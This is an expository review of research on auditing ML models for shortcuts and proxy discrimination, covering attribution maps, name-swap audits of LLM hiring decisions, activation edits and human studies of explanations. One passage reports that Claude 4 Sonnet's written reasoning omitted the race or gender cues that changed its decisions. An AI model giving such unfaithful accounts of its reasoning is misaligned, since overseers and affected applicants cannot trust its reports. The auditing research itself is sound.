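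Attribution maps, which highlight the parts of an image that affect the prediction, usually highlighted the tag when it was present, even for models that ignored it. Adebayo and colleagues compared each map with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. For the dog photographs, maps from four methods scored between 0.71 and 0.88 on models that used the tag and between 0.73 and 0.81 on models that didn't. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur.

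They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). People who hadn't been warned about shortcuts gave a classifier that relied on one a median rating of 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation and 4 without an explanation. The explanations made them more doubtful, but not enough to reject the model. Among people who had been warned, only those using a method called TCAV rejected it, with a median rating of 2. TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user chooses, so it can reveal reliance on a hospital tag only if the user thinks to test for one.

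*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some explanations may reveal an unknown shortcut if researchers compare models trained with and without it. An auditor who has only one finished model cannot make that comparison.

### Shortcuts with no particular location

A saliency map can show which parts of an image a classifier relies on, but not which property of those parts matters. If a hospital's scanner gives every image a slight blue tint, the tint is in every pixel, including those that show a tumour. A map that highlighted the tumour would look reassuring even if the classifier were responding to the tint.

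Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, try to separate the two kinds of evidence by comparing three models. The first is the model under audit. The second learns the same task from data in which the suspected shortcut is roughly balanced, and the third learns to predict the shortcut, such as the patient's sex. If the audited model's map resembles the third model's in ways that the second model's doesn't explain, the method marks those areas as shortcut evidence. It then sorts the images into groups with similar patterns, because a single average map can hide a shortcut that appears in only some images.

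In one test, women accounted for 90% of the training X-rays with fluid around the lungs and 10% of those without it. The method found task evidence in the lungs and shortcut evidence around the breast shadow and in other areas outside the lungs. For one type of network, covering the shortcut areas reduced the accuracy gap between the best and worst groups from 41 points to between 30 and 36.

The method worked less well on tissue slides from several hospitals, where the shortcut was the hospital that supplied the slide. Staining, scanner properties and texture can reveal the hospital, and both kinds of evidence were spread across the image. Covering the supposed shortcut areas widened the difference in accuracy by 4 to 10 points. Achara and colleagues caution that covering parts of an image also makes it unlike the training data, and that their maps don't prove what causes a prediction.

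The groups can still help an auditor decide which images to inspect. Achara and colleagues used error rates from half of the test images to rank the other half by risk, and the riskiest fifth contained much more than a fifth of the errors. But the auditor must name the suspected attribute and have enough data to train the other two models.

Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, do not need to name an attribute. Their classifier learns the task once, sends the training images it got wrong to a separate "hard" branch, and repeats the process. If most waterbirds in the data appear on water and most landbirds on land, a model that relies on the background will mainly misclassify the exceptions. The hard branches ended up with 82% of the landbirds on water and, in a test of hair colour, 73% of the blond men.

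A person still has to look at the images in a hard branch and work out what they have in common. The method also needs exceptions to learn from. In the biographies of male professors and female nurses, gender predicted the label perfectly, so a classifier that relied on gender would have made no errors for the method to sort. Because Garg and colleagues train a new classifier, their method doesn't audit one already in use.

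### Changing only the name on a résumé

In a paired test, the tester makes two copies of an application that differ only in a sign of group membership, usually the name, and compares the decisions. This requires no explanation of how the decisions were made. Economists have long run such tests on human employers, and researchers now run them on language models. The test is a practical version of the search for an incoherent pair.

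In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave language models real résumés with names that suggested a candidate's race and gender, and asked whether to offer an interview. Every prompt included an instruction to avoid bias. In a simple version of the test, the interview rates of Black and White candidates differed by less than 2 percentage points for all four open models.

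They then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Averaged over four versions of the anti-bias instruction, one model's gap rose from 2 points to 11. For some combinations of model, details and instruction, gaps reached 15 points. Whenever gaps appeared, they favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Removing phrases about diversity from the company description made little difference.

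Small changes to the prompt had effects that would have been hard to predict. When the prompt included details about Meta and asked for a plain yes-or-no answer, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points by race. Asking for reasoning before the answer removed the gaps, but they returned when the prompt also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. A developer who had tested only the simple prompt would have seen good results and missed the bias.

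Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, and the model's written reasoning never mentioned either. A model's own account of a decision can be as misleading as an explanation produced by a separate method.

### A small average gap can hide many changed decisions

The direction of the bias has changed as models have developed. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026 on 24,024 pairs of applications for entry-level jobs. The candidates in each pair differed only in name. The oldest model, GPT-3.5, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points. None of the later models significantly favoured White names, and nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points.

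A small average gap doesn't show that a classifier ignores a forbidden input, because effects in opposite directions cancel out. The name changed GPT-3.5's decision in 1,396 pairs (5.8%). The model favoured the White name in 953 of them and the Black name in 443, which leaves an average gap of 2.12 percentage points. Every later model, including the four with no significant gap, made different decisions in at least 547 pairs (2.3%).

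Not all of these changes show that the models used race. Replacing one White-sounding name with another might also change some borderline decisions, and a language model can give different answers to the same request. A tester should measure how often decisions change when a name is replaced with another from the same group, or when the same request is repeated. If swaps between groups change decisions no more often than this, the model may be sensitive to names but not to race.

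### Which signs of identity to change

Applicants reveal their identity through more than their names. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. They kept work history, education and skills the same, but changed the name, title, pronouns, affiliations and some descriptive wording. In one example, the woman's version described an "understanding" professional and "people manager", and the man's described a "technical" professional and "technical lead". Five models, each in two recruiting roles, estimated a salary for every version. The average estimate was higher for men in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

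A second experiment on 300 résumés separated the effect of the name, title and pronouns from that of the wording. The masculine wording raised the salary estimate in all eight combinations of model and role. Changing only the name, title and pronouns to a man's raised it in four of the eight. Where the effect of those details was detectable, it accounted for a third to three fifths of the total gap, so a test that changed only them would have missed much of the gap.

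Whether the rest is bias depends on a judgement about relevance. A recruiter might reasonably pay a technical lead more than a people manager, whatever their sex. But if men and women with the same experience tend to describe it differently, the wording may also be a proxy. (The researchers used a language model to generate the phrases and didn't check them with human raters, so the size of the effect may not carry over to real résumés.)

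Other audits also give conflicting results. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a study of 14.8 million prompts in which different signs of the same group changed models' responses in only partly overlapping ways. It also describes a study of hiring, lending and medical triage that changed only names and found no significant difference in any of its 36 planned comparisons after correction for multiple tests. In that study, whether models rated or ranked applicants mattered about as much as the applicants' demographics.

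### Why a paired test misses unchanged proxies

If decisions change more often than chance would explain, a paired test shows that the model responds to the detail the tester changed. If no decision changes, the result supports the no-forbidden-input claim for the prompts, applicants and signs of identity in the test. Neither result rules out that the model uses proxies in the rest of the application, because that text is identical in both copies.

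The lender that subtracts a standard insurance price from the price charged would pass a test that changes "male" to "female" on men's forms. The insurer charges men $100 more, so the lender's score gives every man an extra point. Changing the form leaves both prices and the score the same, so even a million such pairs wouldn't reveal the extra point.

To detect the proxy, the tester would also have to subtract $100 from the price charged, which requires knowing how sex affects that price. More generally, the tester has to decide which parts of an application would differ if the person belonged to another group, and which of those differences may legitimately affect the decision. Causal definitions of proxies require the same judgements.

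To test the effect of one possible proxy, Karvonen and Marks removed the names from résumés and added membership of an alumni network from either a historically Black college, such as Howard University, or a mostly White one, such as Georgetown. Models still favoured the candidates with links to Black colleges. The colleges were in the same cities and of broadly similar standing, but the models could have been responding to some other difference between them.

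The best evidence that race mattered came from inside the models. Karvonen and Marks averaged each model's internal activity for texts about Black people and for texts about White people, then found the direction that separated the two averages. They moved the activity for every résumé to the midpoint along that direction, and did the same for gender. Unlike the method based on sparse autoencoders, this didn't require anyone to name individual features. The edit reduced the gaps in all their tests to below 2.5 points. It also worked for the college résumés, although they had found the direction using separate texts that had nothing to do with those colleges. An outside tester who can only send résumés to a commercial model can't make this edit.

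## Can people who see the features judge whether they are used fairly?

Most people who have to judge a model cannot edit its internal activity. A regulator, a manager or a rejected applicant usually gets a list of features, perhaps with weights or highlighted words, and must judge the model from that. Researchers have tested how well people do this by giving them models with known faults and varying the information shown.

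### Two features or eight, visible or hidden

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people from Mechanical Turk. The task concerned apartment prices, not fairness, but the design isolates the effect of seeing a model. Participants estimated what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for, with help from a linear model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same prediction. The model used either two of the facts or all eight, and participants either saw its weights or didn't. The two-feature model was

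price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, some of whom had no model. The others guessed what their model would predict before they saw each prediction. People who could see the two-feature model guessed much better than the other groups, by about 0.9 standard deviations. (This effect size and the ones that follow are derived from the published test statistics.) People who could see the eight-feature model guessed worst, so showing the weights helped only when the model had few of them.

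Being able to predict the model's output didn't help people use the model. On ordinary apartments, people who saw the two-feature model followed its predictions no more closely than people who had an eight-feature model whose workings were hidden. Both groups would have been more accurate if they had copied the predictions.

To see who would catch a mistake, the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The formula prices it at $1,516,000, and $700,000 of that comes from the second and third bathrooms. The weights show why the price is too high, but people who saw them corrected it less than people who didn't. The difference was about 0.2 standard deviations, and about 0.3 in a second experiment with 750 new people and prices closer to the US average.

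The harm depended on how the experiment presented the model. In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model, and visible weights then made no difference to how well they corrected its mistakes. In the fourth, with 800 people, visible weights did harm again, but the effect was not statistically significant among people warned that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the weights had distracted people from the apartment itself. A better display could therefore avoid the harm. But visible weights did not make people better at correcting the model, the intended benefit of transparency, in any of the four experiments.

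### Bias through gender and bias through a university

Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested whether people notice bias in a lending model. They took real records of small loans and gave each borrower an invented gender, so that 40% of the women and 60% of the men repaid on time. One version of their model used gender. Another penalised women through a proxy, the borrower's university, which was sometimes a women's college.

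The 350 participants, all in the United States, each judged ten applicants with the model's help. The model predicted on-time repayment for two of the five women and three of the five men. Some participants also saw a chart of how much each feature had raised or lowered the prediction. The model was linear, so the chart was accurate. These are the effects of adding it, where "approved" means that the participant expected the applicant to repay on time:

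| Measure | Model uses gender | Model uses university |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the model's fairness, from 1 to 5 | −0.89 | No significant change |
| Participants who cited unfairness as a reason for disagreeing | +33 points | No significant change |
| Women approved | −13 points | −7 points |
| Men approved | No significant change | No significant change |
| Women's approval rate divided by men's | −0.13 | −0.10 |

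The chart helped people notice the bias when the model used gender but not when it used the university. In both cases it made them approve fewer women, so noticing the bias didn't stop people from following it. Goyal and colleagues suggest that explanations help people rationalise a biased prediction. Participants' comments fit this. Some who saw the chart wrote that an applicant from a women's college hadn't gone to a good college, while those who didn't see it relied on their own opinions of the universities.

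The chart also raised participants' accuracy, by 4 percentage points in the gender version and 2 in the university version. This gain does little to justify the chart, because the researchers had built the data so that women repaid less often, and anyone who moved towards the model's bias would have scored better.

After the first ten applicants, the researchers told all participants that the model's approval rate for women was about 65% of its rate for men, below the 80% that US discrimination law uses as a warning sign. Some participants in the university version also saw how strongly each university was associated with gender. Everyone then judged ten more applicants.

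In the university version, people who had the feature chart and learned only about the bias raised the ratio of women's to men's approval rates by 0.10. Those who also learned about the correlation raised it by 0.16 and lowered their fairness ratings by 0.66. Without the chart, people who learned about both lowered their ratings by 0.42 but didn't significantly change the ratio. One participant who had learned only about the bias thought that Bryn Mawr might be a women's college, but didn't know how to find discrimination in the charts.

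Most of this gain only reversed the harm from the feature chart. People who had the chart and both disclosures rated the model as less fair than people who had neither, but their approval ratio was just 0.03 higher, which could easily be chance. No group judged the second ten applicants without a disclosure, so practice or the fairness questions asked between the two rounds may also explain part of the gain.

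Readers are likely to make the same mistake with the college row in the loan example. When they see "college attended", they will probably think about how good the college is, and nothing in the table would prompt them to ask who goes there.

### When the highlighted words look relevant

Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 600 people to decide whether online biographies belonged to professors or teachers. The researchers trained two models with no words in common. One used words relevant to the task, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten", and the other used words that predict gender, including pronouns, "husband" and "engineering".

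The researchers then picked 14 biographies for which the two models gave the same recommendations. Eight recommendations were right, and the six mistakes all followed stereotypes, with three female professors classed as teachers and three male teachers classed as professors. Participants saw the recommendations with the first model's words highlighted, the second model's words highlighted, or no highlighting.

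People who saw task-relevant words gave their model an average fairness rating of 3.53 out of 5, and people who saw gendered words gave theirs 2.54, a large gap of about one standard deviation. The second model did rely on gendered words, and participants were right to rate it lower for that. But the two models treated these 14 people identically, so the difference in ratings didn't reflect a difference in outcomes.

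The highlighting didn't help people find the mistakes. Accuracy was 59.5% without it, 56.9% with task-relevant words highlighted and 58.0% with gendered words highlighted, and these differences could be due to chance. People who gave the lowest fairness ratings overrode 52% of the recommendations, compared with 31% for those who gave the highest. But people who gave lower ratings overrode both correct and incorrect recommendations more often, in about the same proportion. *When Should Humans Override AI?*, Gallaga's summary from the University of Texas, reports an overall difference of 4.5 percentage points between the two kinds of highlighting.

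Highlighting changed how errors were distributed between women and men. Without it, participants misclassified 41.3% of the female professors and 21.9% of the male ones as teachers, a gap of about 19 points. Highlighting gendered words cut the gap to 9.7 points, while highlighting task-relevant words widened it. With gendered words highlighted, participants became more willing to call any woman a professor, whether or not she was one. An auditor who looked only at the gap might mistake this for people correcting the model.

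Schoeffer and colleagues found that signs of gender bias made people resist a model, but in the loan experiment people followed the model more closely after seeing such signs. The tasks and displays differ in too many ways to tell why the results conflict. Developers therefore can't assume that people who see a model using gender will correct for it.

### Showing people the bias itself

Another approach is to show people a measurement of the model's bias along with its features. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) tried this with 48 laypeople in the United States. Participants decided whether to grant parole to invented candidates whose criminal histories came from the COMPAS data. Black and White candidates had the same histories, so race could not help predict reoffending.

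Each participant judged 8 candidates alone, 16 with an AI recommendation, and 32 with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's supposed racial bias. The researchers made up the recommendations and the bias figures instead of using a real model. The difference between each participant's accuracy for Black and for White candidates averaged 26.6 points when they judged alone, 16.7 with a recommendation, and 11.1 with a recommendation and a chart. Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made decisions fairer.

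The different numbers of candidates could explain the whole trend. Overall accuracy was about 60% in every condition. Someone who is right 60% of the time regardless of race would still show an average gap of about 27 points over 8 candidates, 19 over 16 and 14 over 32, because small samples vary more. The measured gaps are no larger than these. The researchers report that a simulation before the study found no significant effect of the unequal numbers, but given this calculation, the experiment probably needs repeating with equal numbers. Showing people the bias directly may still be a good idea, and the loan experiment somewhat supports it.

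### Accurate details about a discriminatory model

In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (July 2026), Correll, Havens and Nourani tested a model that nobody should accept. It predicts whether law graduates will pass the bar exam using a single rule, that Black men fail and everyone else passes. The rule is 93.7% accurate on records of about 20,000 candidates, but predicting that everyone will pass would be 94.8% accurate.

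The 83 participants each reviewed eight candidates and judged whether each would pass. All of them saw the candidate's details, the model's prediction and a note on who had developed the model. One group saw nothing else. A second group also saw figures on the model's accuracy. A third group saw all of this plus charts of how the candidate compared with others and short profiles of three similar candidates. All the information was true, but the profiles gave the similar candidates' real exam results instead of the model's predictions, which made the rule harder to spot.

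The third group agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the other two. Group differences explained about 14% of the variation in agreement. Average trust scores were 16.8 in the first group and 25.3 in the third. In written comments, 12 of the 28 people in the first group raised a concern about race or gender, a larger share than in either of the other groups.

The results for fairness ratings are weaker. On a seven-point scale, the first group rated the model's fairness across races at 3.9, and the other two groups rated it at 4.8. Ratings of gender bias, overall bias and ethics didn't differ significantly between the groups. Each group had fewer than 30 people, so the experiment could have missed moderate effects.

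Participants saw the candidates' features but never the model's rule. Each profile included grades and other academic details that the model ignored, and no participant worked out what the model used. The rule fits in one sentence, and anyone who read it would immediately know that it depends on race and sex. The results are therefore a strong warning about developers who publish a list of available inputs, but they provide little evidence about developers who publish the complete rule. Correll and colleagues also added several kinds of detail at once, so we can't tell which kind raised trust the most.

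### What the results imply for expert auditors

Most of these participants were members of the public who spent an hour or less on a task. A professional auditor has more time, can ask for data and knows what to look for. For example, an auditor of the bar exam model could compare its accuracy with the 94.8% achieved by predicting that everyone passes, then ask for its predictions by race and sex.

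Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues provide an encouraging example themselves. They could see that their model put a high price on bathrooms, and used this to design apartments that it would misprice. They point out that this would have been harder with a hidden model. The participants had the same weights but were pricing apartments, while the researchers were looking for cases where the model would fail, which is much closer to an auditor's job.

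But expertise doesn't guarantee success. Correll and colleagues cite earlier work in which self-described AI experts regularly misread explanations. The dog-classifier experiment by Adebayo and colleagues, in which about half of the participants had trained a model, also gives little reason to rely on expertise. Professional knowledge of the subject may not be enough either, since doctors corrected little of the health-care algorithm's bias, although they saw only its scores. Even experts need data about people, such as which groups attend which colleges.

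Automated tests can't settle how well human auditors would do. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) examined whether sparse autoencoder features could reveal that a developer had trained a model on toxic comments. The three most important features contained nearly all the useful information, but the study used a language model in place of a human judge. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025), which included a small study of people auditing hate-speech models, found signs that how people interpret explanations differs from how automatic methods score them.

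A better test would give auditors both sound models and models with planted faults, and record how often they approve each kind. Suppose an auditor approves 80% of the sound models and 20% of the faulty ones. Approval is then four times as likely for a sound model, so it is evidence that the model is sound. If the auditor approves 80% of both, approval provides no evidence of soundness, however carefully the auditor read the features.
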